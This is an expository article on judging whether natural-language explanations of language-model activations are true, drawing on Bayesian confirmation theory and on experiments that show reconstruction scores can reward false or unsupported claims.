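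To assess a claim that the text refers to the *Sillok*, we likewise need to ask how the explanation would have scored if the activation had encoded some other title. If the same wording would have scored just as badly, a bad score is no reason to give up the claim.

A failed prediction can support a theory. Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating currents. The measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two, but physicists still took it as strong support for the idea, because an effect anywhere near that size would have been very unlikely without such currents. They could see this only because they had the measurement, not just a report that the prediction had failed.

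Dorling also describes results that are too good to be true. He thinks that if a subject in a test of extrasensory perception named a thousand cards without a mistake, this should discredit the claims for such powers. Even believers expect the powers to be unreliable, so cheating would better explain the score. The same reasoning applies to the reader that produces a pass 95% of the time regardless of the claims.

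Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls Dorling's exercise a homework problem in which one knows which hypothesis the scientists blamed and has to find probabilities that give the same answer. If the two hypotheses are exchanged throughout, in the likelihoods as well as the priors, Newton's theory falls to 0.003 and the auxiliary survives. She also objects to Dorling's figure of 0.003 for the auxiliary. The weakness of the evidence that tidal friction is negligible is a good reason not to blame Newton's theory, but showing that tidal friction caused the discrepancy would need separate evidence.

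Dorling can reply that he estimated what astronomers of the time believed, and that his conclusion holds even when the numbers change a lot. This answers the suspicion that he chose the numbers to fit his conclusion, but it doesn't justify the astronomers' beliefs, which is what Mayo asks for.

### Who ends up taking the blame

In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a formula that needs only priors. Let *h* be the central hypothesis, *a* the auxiliary and *d* a result that contradicts the two together. If the result affects *h* only by ruling out that combination, then:

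$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{1 - P(a \mid h)}{1 - P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}\;P(h)$$

*h* loses a smaller share of its probability if it was more probable at the start, and it loses more if the auxiliary was more probable.

The weakness of Strevens's formula is that it counts only the effect of refuting the combination of theory and auxiliary. With Dorling's priors, it gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.78 and the auxiliary 0.13, far from the 0.897 and 0.003 of the full calculation. It leaves out the evidence against Newton's rivals, so its answer would be right if every rival had predicted the Moon's acceleration. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that Strevens's simplifying assumption is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. Strevens answered that they had misunderstood his aim, which was to isolate the part of the change that comes from refuting the combination,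 not to calculate the whole change. That is a fair defence, but someone deciding whether to believe a claim needs the whole change.

*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) uses Strevens's formula to explain why people often keep a belief when the evidence seems to go against it. Gershman argues that this behavior, which psychologists tend to attribute to bias, can also follow from ordinary Bayesian reasoning if the belief starts with a strong prior and an auxiliary hypothesis can be blamed instead.

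Interpretability researchers could easily find themselves in this position. Suppose two colleagues see an explanation get a poor score. The first had given a probability of 0.9 to a claim in the explanation and 0.5 to the assumption that the reader takes the explanation literally. The second had given the reverse. By Strevens's formula, the first should now give the claim 0.82 and the assumption 0.09, and the second should again give the reverse. Both have calculated correctly from the same score, yet they now disagree more than before. A separate test of the reader, on texts where both colleagues know the answers, would bring their views closer together, but more scores from the same reader would not obviously do so.

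Gershman acknowledges that his argument assumes that once someone gives up the original auxiliary hypothesis, whatever replaces it makes the result nearly certain. He shows that this follows if people consider only a few auxiliaries plausible and expect each to determine what happens, and he cites evidence that people do think this way. In one experiment, participants suggested rules that might define a set of numbers between 1 and 1,000, and 83% of their rules covered no more than a fifth of the range. Four-year-olds who see a cause work only some of the time tend to infer a hidden obstacle rather than attribute the failures to chance.

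Those findings are about people, and we have little reason to make the same assumptions about reconstructors. A score can be poor because the reader misunderstood a word or because the explanation left out something important, though neither problem guarantees a poor score. The score alone is therefore weak evidence that the reader misread the explanation, even though misreading is a natural excuse.

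### Credit for claims that did nothing

A good score creates a different problem, because a claim can share the credit without having contributed to the score. Suppose the explanation also contains a claim X, that the text was first printed in an even-numbered year. X has a prior of 0.5, and its truth doesn't affect the chance of a pass. If we trust the reader again, a pass still raises the probability of "A and X" from 0.40 to 0.49, but only because it raises the probability of A.

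Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. It first arose for theories on which evidence confirms any hypothesis that logically implies that evidence. If Newton's mechanics implies that planets move in ellipses, then Newton's mechanics plus creationism implies it too, so the ellipses would confirm the combination.

Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, accept that the evidence raises the pair but show that it supports the pair less than the relevant part alone. They call X irrelevant if adding it to a hypothesis H does not change how probable H makes the evidence E, that is, if P(E | H ∧ X) = P(E | H). Bayes' rule then gives:

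$$P(H \land X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H \land X)}{P(E)}\,P(H \land X) = \frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H)}\,P(H \land X)$$

Subtracting the prior of the pair from both sides gives its gain:

$$P(H \land X \mid E) - P(H \land X) = P(X \mid H)\,\big[P(H \mid E) - P(H)\big]$$

In the Korean case, the probability of A rises by 0.17, and the probability of "A and X" rises by half as much. The Bayes factor shows a larger difference, at 8.7 for A alone and 1.4 for the pair. But dividing the posterior by the prior gives 1.22 for both, so by that measure adding X does not reduce the support. Hawthorne and Fitelson acknowledge this exception, and Fitelson has argued elsewhere that the Bayes factor is the better measure.

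A pair of claims can never be more probable than either claim alone, but Hawthorne and Fitelson reject this as a quicker answer because a hypothesis's probability after the evidence does not show how much the evidence supported it. For instance, after a fail with the doubtful reader, A is still more probable than B, although the fail counted mainly against A.

Their definition also covers claims related to H, which matters for explanations because details usually depend on topics. Suppose the activation has an even chance of encoding the *Sillok* if it encodes the Joseon dynasty, and no chance otherwise. The prior for B is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, as before. Suppose also that the test is now completely insensitive to the title. A pass raises B to 0.49, more than the 0.41 it reached when the test was slightly sensitive to the title. The increase is legitimate, but it comes entirely from greater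 confidence in the dynasty claim, and B can never exceed 0.5, however many tests A passes. A reader of the explanation could have reached the same figure for B by trusting the topic and knowing how often texts on Joseon history mention the *Sillok*.

### Support that reaches every part

Gerhard Schurz, another philosopher of science, argues that it isn't enough to show that irrelevant claims weaken the support for the whole. Suppose someone rolls a die and reports an even number. The probability of "it landed on six" rises from 1/6 to 1/3. If there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, the probability of "it landed on four or six, and it will rain tomorrow" also rises from 1/6 to 1/3. All the measures above give these two hypotheses the same support, even though the report has no bearing on the rain.

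He proposes a stricter notion, genuine confirmation. He divides a hypothesis into content elements, roughly the smallest separate statements that it implies. Evidence fully confirms the hypothesis only if it raises the probability of every part that goes beyond the evidence itself. If no result bears on one element, the whole hypothesis can never become more probable than that element. If X stays at 0.5, "A and X" can therefore never rise above 0.5, even after a thousand passes that make A practically certain.

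Someone who wants to rely on a particular claim should ask for something close to this. But as a yes-or-no requirement, it is too easy to meet. In the first example, a pass raises the probability of B, the *Sillok* claim, from 0.400 to 0.413, which is enough to qualify. Schurz also has a graded version, which averages the gains over all the parts. Measured as differences in probability, the gains here are 0.17 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.08 for the two together, for an average of about 0.09. But this average is another single number for the whole explanation, and it doesn't show which claim gained.

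Passing a test can even make an explanation as a whole more probable while making every claim in it less probable. *How to Confirm the Conjunction of Disconfirmed Hypotheses* (2022) proves that this is possible. Suppose a made-up explanation of an activation claims that the speaker in a conversation is a doctor and that the listener is a patient. The probability that both claims are true is 0.1, and the other three combinations have a probability of 0.3 each. If both are true, the explanation passes 90% of the time. If both are false because a patient is talking to a doctor, it still passes 80% of the time, since the activation is much the same. If only one is false, it passes 10% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that both claims are true from 0.10 to 0.23, but it lowers the probability of each claim from 0.40 to 0.31, because it also makes the reversed roles more probable.

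### The numbers a score leaves out

All these calculations depend on probabilities someone has to supply. Ten claims can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, and a full calculation needs a prior and a chance of passing for each combination. Adding a yes-or-no hypothesis about the reader doubles the number of combinations. A whole-explanation test supplies only one score. Treating the claims as independent makes the list of priors much shorter, but the example of the doctor and the patient shows that also treating each claim's effect on the score as separate can go badly wrong.

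Past error rates can provide some of the priors. Claims about themes hold up more often than claims about exact details, so a researcher can reasonably give them a higher prior. But nobody can check the input text to see whether the model suspects it is being tested, so the prior for that claim is largely a matter of opinion. If the Bayes factor is close to 1, the posterior will be close to the prior and will also be largely opinion.

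The chances of passing are harder to estimate. The fraction of variance explained does not show how often an explanation passes when a particular claim in it is false. Editing an explanation can show how a claim's wording affects the score, but this changes the text while keeping the activation fixed. A Bayes factor requires keeping the text fixed and comparing activations for which it is true with activations for which it is false.

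Even if researchers know only one of the missing numbers, the chance of a pass when the claim is false, they can limit how much a pass should raise their confidence in the claim. Because no probability is greater than 1, the Bayes factor for a pass is at most 1 divided by that chance. If explanations that name the wrong book still pass 80% of the time, a pass can multiply the odds on the title by at most 1.25, which would raise the probability of B from 0.40 to at most about 0.45. Researchers can estimate the chance of a false claim passing fairly easily when they can check the claim against the input text, if they are willing to assume that the activation encodes what the text says.

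## Why a good score does not require true claims

An explanation that contains false claims can easily pass a reconstruction test, because the score compares two vectors. The explanation's words affect the score only through the vector that the reconstructor produces from them. An entirely false explanation therefore gets the same score as an entirely true one if the reconstructor produces the same vector from both.

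Different vectors can get the same score too. Because the vectors all have length one, the error depends only on the angle between the reconstruction and the activation. An activation of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 entries, so its direction can vary in 3,583 independent ways. Fixing the angle leaves 3,582 of them free to vary. An explanation that gets the topic right but the tone wrong can have exactly the same error as one that does the reverse.

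Denamganaï proves a more general result. Take a trained verbalizer and reconstructor, and choose any rule σ that exchanges texts one for one, such as swapping "Joseon" and "Ming" wherever they occur. Apply the rule to everything the verbalizer writes, and undo it before the text reaches the reconstructor. The two changes cancel:

$$(AR \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ AV) = AR \circ AV$$

The reconstructions haven't changed, so neither has any score based on the round trip. But an explanation that correctly named the Joseon dynasty now names the Ming. Even the highest score cannot guarantee that someone who reads the words in their ordinary sense will learn anything true.

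The proof is about NLAs that could exist. As Denamganaï notes, high scores and true claims might still go together among the NLAs that people train. If they do, it is because of the other parts of the training. The supervised stage and the Kullback–Leibler penalty keep the verbalizer close to the style of Claude's summaries, which makes it unlikely to swap "Joseon" and "Ming" throughout. They do much less to stop it from naming the wrong king, because the wrong name fits the style as well as the right one.

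### The best score an explanation can get

An explanation gets a good score by narrowing down the activations it could have come from. Lek and colleagues calculate the best possible score for a given text. Let H be the activation and z the explanation, and let μ(z) be the average of all the activations for which the verbalizer would write z, weighted by how often it does so. The reconstructor has only z to go on, so it must return the same vector u for all of them. If every vector has length one, its expected squared error is 2 − 2u·μ(z). This is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ(z), which gives:

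$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H - u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

If all the activations behind z point in the same direction, their average has length one and the best error is zero. The more they spread out, the more they cancel in the average, and the closer the best error gets to 2. The formula depends on which activations lead the verbalizer to write z, not on what z means or whether it is true.

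A false claim can therefore improve the score. Suppose the verbalizer writes "The text concerns the Joseon dynasty" for two equally common kinds of activation, one from passages about the sixteenth century and one from passages about the nineteenth. For simplicity, assume that all activations of one kind point in the same direction and that the two directions are 60° apart. The average then has a length of about 0.87, and the best possible error is 0.27.

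Now suppose the verbalizer adds "and mentions King Jungjong" for every sixteenth-century passage and "and mentions King Gojong" for every nineteenth-century one. Each explanation now corresponds to a single direction, so the lowest possible error is zero. For a passage about King Seonjo, who came to the throne in 1567, the claim about Jungjong is false, but the reconstructor still recovers the activation perfectly. It would not need a private code, which a later section discusses, because Jungjong reigned from 1506 to 1544 and any reader who knows some Korean history can link his name to the sixteenth century.

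If the verbalizer had instead added "The text is about Korean history", the best error would have stayed at 0.27. That claim is true of all these passages, but it already follows from the claim about the dynasty, so it doesn't narrow the possibilities any further.

The same reasoning shows how an NLA can reach a high FVE while getting most details wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the variance among activations comes from differences between topics and 30% from differences within a topic. A reconstructor that uses only the topic and returns that topic's average activation reaches an FVE of 0.7, whatever else the explanation says. (The FVE is somewhat lower if the average must be rescaled to length one.) FVE therefore depends on which texts a researcher uses to measure it. If the texts are varied, an NLA can raise its FVE just by identifying the topic, such as by distinguishing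 a recipe from a court chronicle.

A good score is much harder to get on a narrower collection. In one test on competition mathematics problems, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B often did worse than a baseline that always returned the average direction for such problems. Its reconstruction was closer to the activation than the baseline on only 10 of the 39 easier problems that Qwen solved. Much of the error came from a constant offset. After correcting for it, more than three-quarters of the reconstructions on the easier problems were closer than the baseline, so the explanations did contain some information about which problem the model was working on. But when the experimenter changed only the key number in a problem, the reconstruction showed almost no sign of the change.

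### True information that earns no reward

A true and informative claim can also fail to improve the score. Lek and colleagues show this with a two-dimensional example in which the activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down:

$$(1,0),\quad (-1,0),\quad (0,1),\quad (0,-1)$$

Without an explanation, the possible activations average to zero and the best expected error is 2. A truthful explanation that the activation is horizontal eliminates half the possibilities, but right and left also average to zero, so the best expected error is still 2. If the reconstructor guesses that the activation points right, its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. On average, the verbalizer would get no extra reward for this information.

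The example shows that the problem comes from asking for a single best guess. A better reconstructor would not help, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one. Real activations are not arranged so neatly, though, and we can't use the example to estimate how much true information ordinary NLA training leaves unrewarded.

Lek and colleagues therefore designed Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a different task. Given the explanation and a copy of the activation corrupted with random noise, the reconstructor has to work out what the noise was. An explanation helps if it rules out activations that are consistent with the noisy copy.

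In the example, the true activation is (1, 0) and the noise has moved it to (0.55, 0.5). At this noise level, a reader without the explanation should give "right" a probability of 51% and "up" 44%. The reader's best estimate of the activation is then about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation rules out "up", which moves the best estimate to (0.91, 0) and cuts the error to 0.01. So the claim that the activation is horizontal now earns a reward.

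The amount of noise matters. With very little, the reconstructor can recover the activation without reading the explanation. With nothing but noise, the task turns back into ordinary reconstruction. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the error over a wide range of noise levels:

$$R(h,z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\rVert^2 \, d\lambda$$

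Here ε is the noise, $x_\lambda$ is the noisy activation, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. λ is the log signal-to-noise ratio, so $x_\lambda$ is mostly noise when λ is low. The reward is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor assigns to the true activation given the explanation, up to a term that is the same for every explanation of that activation. In the example with four directions, the horizontal explanation raises the expected reward by about log 2, or one bit, because it halves the possibilities.

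Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three open models and had a language model judge the explanations. The Behaviour score in the table, out of 100, measures how well a blind reader predicted the target model's response.

| Target model | Training | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Classification accuracy | Behaviour | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 79.7% | 74.9 | 1.63 |
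| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 72.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 84.2% | 82.4 | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 84.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 77.5% | 73.6 | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 69.6 | 0.75 |

The share of bad claims fell by 8 to 17 percentage points, while the explanations remained about as useful to a blind reader. However, the source text still did not support most of the claims. Like the old reward, the new one depends on how well the explanation predicts the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still favour unsupported wording. They also caution that the runs differed in other ways, so the new reward may not account for the whole improvement.

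### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld reach a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds. They argue that a description used to rebuild a state has to distinguish that state from others but does not have to explain what the state does. They separate identifying clauses, which specify the state, from characterizing clauses, which describe its role in the model.

In the example of the state that fires on "sorry" and "unfortunately", the explanation identifies the state by listing those words and characterizes it by claiming that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list already gives the reconstructor all the information it needs, deleting the claim would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed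 vector.

Šekrst and Geld give another example, in which researchers had already established an internal state's role. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 represents Texas before it answers "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the internal feature for Texas and replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The original internal state could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Both descriptions pick out Texas, but only the first indicates how the model got there from the question. They would still score equally if the reconstructor recovered Texas and nothing else. Šekrst and Geld concede that this is an idealisation, since a real activation carries much more than Texas and the two phrases would not reconstruct it identically.

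One objection is that changing a characterizing word sometimes changes the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, the reconstructed vector changed enough to alter the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word picked out a different region of activation space. This does not settle whether the state there is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give certain answers.

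That seems right, but it also shows that the line between the two kinds of clause is not fixed. A model about to soften bad news may well have a different activation from one reading someone else's apology. If so, the claim about softening bad news helps identify the state because it is true. But a false claim could move the vector just as far in the right direction and get the same score.

Denamganaï's lineups show that explanations can be much better at identifying a conversation than at describing it accurately. Given explanations from the Qwen NLA, a language model ranked the true account of a conversation above accounts of other conversations about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It ranked the true account above altered versions of that account 62% of the time. Given an explanation of the wrong conversation, it still did so 56% of the time, because the wording of the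 accounts revealed some of the answers.

This is roughly what one would expect, because the training never requires an explanation to rule out a similar but false account. Some of the missing detail may also not have been in the activation for the verbalizer to report. A linear probe on the activation did little better with the altered accounts, although a general probe like this can miss information that a more specialised one would find.

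### How many claims are false

More specific claims tend to be less accurate. For the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, which had an FVE of about 0.61, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about exact details such as quotations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were usually still related to the text, like the claim about the *Sillok*.

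The NLAs Anthropic released for open models do worse. Lek and colleagues split these NLAs' explanations into separate claims and counted the claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Released NLA | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation's tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
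| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

One example in the study shows how a blind reader could do so well at classifying texts and picking continuations with explanations from these same NLAs, despite their false claims. The source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man named Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen explanation says that "his actual full name is Kristopher Ellis" and gives two more names, also wrong. But it does convey that the text is about a person and is in the middle of giving his real name. A reader who knows that much can answer most questions about the kind of text it is and reject unrelated continuations.

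Someone who wanted to know the man's name would be badly misled. Whether a 93% error rate is alarming therefore depends on how people use the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for themes rather than for individual claims, which fits these numbers. But the claims that matter most in a safety investigation tend to be specific, such as the claim that a model has a particular hidden goal.

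Šekrst and Geld propose that anyone who publishes explanations should also publish the error rate for claims that people can check, and treat it as a lower bound on the error rate for claims that they cannot. Publishing the rate is clearly sensible, but treating it as a lower bound needs an argument, because a claim that is harder to check is not necessarily more likely to be false. A verbalizer might be very bad at names, which people can check, but quite good at reporting that a model is suspicious. When nothing better is available, the published rate is a reasonable first estimate for the claims that people cannot check, but it could be too high or too low.

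They also suggest listing identifying claims and characterizing claims in separate fields, and marking the characterizing claims as hypotheses until someone has tested them by intervening on the model. This would at least stop readers from assuming that one good score covers both kinds of claim.

### Similar scores with very different error rates

Experiments have both raised and lowered the share of true claims in explanations without a matching change in the reconstruction score. That should have been hard to do if reconstruction required true claims.

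Zhang and Turner tried to train an NLA to make false claims. For the supervised stage, they told Claude to write false statements related to the text instead of its usual guesses. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. They then trained the verbalizer and reconstructor together in the usual way, with Qwen2.5-7B as the target, and compared the resulting NLA with one that had started from Claude's usual guesses. Another Claude model judged how many of the claims were plausible given the text.

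| Starting statements | FVE after supervised stage | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after supervised stage | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start had a much lower FVE at first, but joint training closed nearly all of the gap without making its claims much more plausible. The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although the ordinary one made about ten times as many plausible claims. Denamganaï cites this as evidence that his worry applies in practice. The NLA with the false start is not simply a relabelled copy of the ordinary one, so it shows that relabelling is not the only way real training can produce a good score without true claims.

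Two things could explain why the false statements scored so well. First, they were partly true. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when instructed to make everything up, and the last word seems to matter a great deal for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which deals with the end of the text, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the falsehoods varied with the text. If Claude tends to invent one sort of story for advertisements and another for library catalogues, the reconstructor can learn to tell the two kinds of text apart by the story.

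By contrast, training removed a falsehood that was the same in every explanation. In another run, Zhang and Turner had Claude end every explanation with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed," and the sentence disappeared completely within 100 steps of joint training. A sentence that appears in every explanation doesn't help distinguish one activation from another, and it uses up part of the 150-token limit. For the same reason, training would probably also remove a sentence that was always true, such as "The model is processing text."

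The experiment is limited as evidence about NLAs in general because it compares the ordinary NLA, whose claims are mostly implausible, with one whose claims are almost all implausible. An NLA with mostly true claims might score better than both.

A description can score well even if its writer never had access to the activation. On the mathematics problems, researchers looked for signs of the model's reasoning in explanations from open NLAs. Those explanations reconstructed the activations no better than descriptions a language model could plausibly make up from the problem and the model's answer. They were easy to match, because the NLAs reconstructed those activations poorly. Still, when an explanation mentions a formula or an intermediate result, its score gives little reason to think that the model used it. The verbalizer might have worked out roughly what the problem was and filled in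 a likely solution.

### Adding a reward for accuracy

The opposite experiment is to reward true claims directly. A developer working with Qwen 3.6-27B first trained an NLA in the standard way, which raised its FVE from 0.185 to 0.413. A language model judged that about 90% of the specific claims in its explanations were unsupported by the input text. The developer then added a fact-checking term to the reward. A program finds the names and numbers in an explanation and calculates the share that appear in the input text. An explanation that mentions Jake and the number 17 gets 0.5 if only Jake appears in the text.

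| Further training steps | Share of names and numbers found in the text | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.413 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

The share of supported names and numbers more than tripled, while the FVE barely changed. Ten language models acting as judges chose the new explanations over the old ones 84% of the time. They chose explanations from after standard joint training over those from before it only 55% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

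Together with Zhang and Turner's result, this one shows that verbalizers can make many more or many fewer supported claims with little effect on FVE. This result also suggests that improving accuracy need not worsen reconstruction.

The fact-checking measure is crude, however. It looks for exact matches, so it counts "Jake" as correct in the sentence "Jake is dead" even if the text says Jake is alive. A verbalizer could also raise its share of names counted as correct by mentioning only those it is most confident about. The experiment covered one model, whose FVE was well below the 0.6 to 0.8 of the original NLAs.

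A fact-checking term has a deeper problem. It rewards claims for being true of the input text, which is not always what researchers want to know. In one case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that they had rigged to return 492, but it reported the correct answer, 491. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and a separate method of tracing the model's computation supported this. But 491 did not yet appear in the text, so a fact-checking term would have counted it as an error and trained the verbalizer not to mention it. Lek and colleagues considered supervising their own method with the source text but decided against it, partly because this would draw explanations away from information that only the activation can provide.

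Zhao and colleagues avoid this conflict by building a tool that only tries to recover the source text, so the text is the right standard for it. Their method, AVPO, rewards the tool when a separate, unchanging model can answer questions from the recovered text and when the wording is close to the original. Training pushes the tool towards the better of two attempts to recover text from the same activation. Compared with the strongest alternative they tested, this improved recovery of the gist by up to 17.1 percentage points and of details by up to 9.3. Because the question-answering model never adapts to the tool, the two cannot develop a private way of using words, as a verbalizer and reconstructor trained together might. But the method is designed to recover what the model read, and has no obvious way to reward a correct report of what the model was planning.

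### Does training make false claims more common?

The two main studies of false claims seem to disagree about whether such claims become more common during joint training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect the rate of false claims to fall. When they deleted single claims, in an experiment described in the next section, removing a true claim generally damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, so training that rewards good reconstruction might be expected to favour true claims. They suggest that, because the rate stayed flat, joint training is less likely to be directly encouraging false claims. Šekrst and Geld take the flat rate as a sign that the supposed pressure towards accuracy does not exist.

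Training does not necessarily reduce false claims, because the verbalizer often cannot distinguish true details from false ones. If the activation does not clearly encode which king the text mentions, the verbalizer can either name a likely king or leave the name out. The true name would help the reconstruction most, but a wrong king from the right century may still help more than no name. In that case, training will favour guessing, even though true claims help more on average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since deleting a false claim related to the text damaged the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated false claim.

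Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured the trend. Lek and colleagues report strong correlations between FVE and what they call a confabulation index, at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. But only half of this index measures unsupported claims. The other half counts writing defects, such as unfinished sentences and repetition. Each half is measured relative to its level at the start of joint training:

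$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

R is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, and D is the number of writing defects per explanation. If D rose from 0.7 to 1.5, about the increase the study found, and R stayed the same, the index would still rise from 1 to 1.57. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily during training, so such an index would probably have risen in their study too.

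The writing defects do not explain the whole difference. Late in standard training, Lek and colleagues' separate measures of unsupported content had risen by up to 11 percentage points, a smaller change than the correlations suggest. In Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA, plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

Several other differences between the studies could explain their different results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked with large Claude models, allowed explanations of up to about 500 tokens, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Lek and colleagues worked with much smaller open models, limited explanations to 150 tokens, and used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, which had to label each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Claude wrote the starting summaries in the original study and a Qwen model wrote them in the later one, but this is unlikely to be the main reason,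 because Zhang and Turner used summaries by Claude and still saw accuracy fall. The target model is a more likely reason, since both studies that found a decline used small open models. Separating its effect from that of the shorter explanations would require an experiment that changes only one of them.

The kinds of claims that explanations contain may also change during training. Lek and colleagues found that explanations became much better at distinguishing a text from a close variant with a different answer, such as one that changes who lent the book to whom. The explanations were therefore becoming more specific while their claims were becoming less reliable, and the accuracy figures for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate how these trends could be connected. Suppose half the claims in an explanation are about themes, which are right 64% of the time, and half are about exact details, which are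 right 24% of the time, so that 44% of all the claims are right. If training reduces themes to a quarter of the claims, overall accuracy drops to 34%, even though the verbalizer is still just as accurate about each kind of claim.

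## Removing or altering one claim at a time

Researchers can test a single claim by changing it and measuring how far the reconstruction score drops. The idea comes from ablation, in which researchers disable one part of a neural network to find out what it contributed. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) describes a method of erasing an input word, one entry of the vector that represents a word, or one hidden unit, and checking how the model's decision changes. The erased part was important if the decision gets worse, and was misleading the model if the decision improves.

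The survey *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) describes how to turn this into a measure of importance by averaging the relative change in the log-probability of the correct answer over a collection of texts. Such an average isn't possible for a claim in an explanation, because the claim describes only one activation.

Researchers have also edited the intermediate reasoning steps that many language models write out before they answer. Šekrst and Geld recount that when researchers cut these steps short or inserted errors into them, the answer often stayed the same, which suggests that it had not depended on the written steps.

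To apply the method to an explanation z, a researcher splits it into claims and makes a copy in which only one claim, c, is different. The measure for deleted claims, $\Delta_i$, then extends to any kind of edit:

$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here r is any reconstruction score for which higher is better, and $z_{\neg c}$ is the edited copy. The claim is grounded if the drop Δr(c) is larger than a chosen threshold. A negative Δr(c) means the explanation scored higher after the edit.

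### Three ways to edit a claim

The researcher can delete the claim, mask its words with a neutral filler, or flip it, which means replacing it with a different claim and leaving the rest alone. For the claim that a text refers to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the edits might look like this:

| Edit | Edited claim | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | (nothing) | Did this sentence help the reconstruction at all? |
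| Mask | The text refers to something. | Did the title help, apart from the sentence around it? |
| Flip | The text refers to the *Samguk Sagi*. | Did this title help more than another one? |

(The *Samguk Sagi* is a chronicle of earlier Korean kingdoms.)

Deleting a claim can lower the score for reasons unrelated to its content, because the explanation gets shorter and a later sentence may refer to something now missing. Masking the claim with filler keeps the length and structure, but the filler is unusual text that may itself disturb the reconstruction. Flipping the claim avoids both problems because it leaves an ordinary explanation of about the same length, but the result then depends on the replacement.

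The result of altering a claim can depend heavily on the replacement. In an experiment with a specially trained version of Pythia-160M, a small open model, Dingeto took words that the verbalizer had correctly reported and replaced them with words that did not occur in the text. Random replacements lowered the score by 0.173 on average, but replacements chosen to keep the score as high as possible lowered it by only 0.022. With a threshold of 0.05, a typical word would therefore count as grounded under random replacement but not under the chosen one. Because a flip compares two specific statements, its result means little unless the researcher also reports the alternative.

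### Deleting true and false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could help identify false claims. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on texts similar to those used in pretraining, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each explanation and judge them against the text. They then deleted the claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose.

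On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text also raised the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both patterns were noisy in individual texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the reconstructor is "only a weak per-claim verifier".

Even a real difference in averages can be of little use for judging a particular claim. Suppose, for illustration, that deleting a true claim raises the error noticeably 30% of the time and deleting a false one does so 20% of the time. A noticeable rise then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5. In these explanations, 28% of claims about named entities were accurate, so a noticeable rise would bring the probability for such a claim to about 37%, which means it would still probably be false.

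Šekrst and Geld argue that the experiment measured how close claims lie to the activation, not whether they are true. They reason that if the score tracked truth, deleting a false claim should have the same effect whether or not the claim was related to the text. In their view, true claims do better only because they tend to lie closest to the activation.

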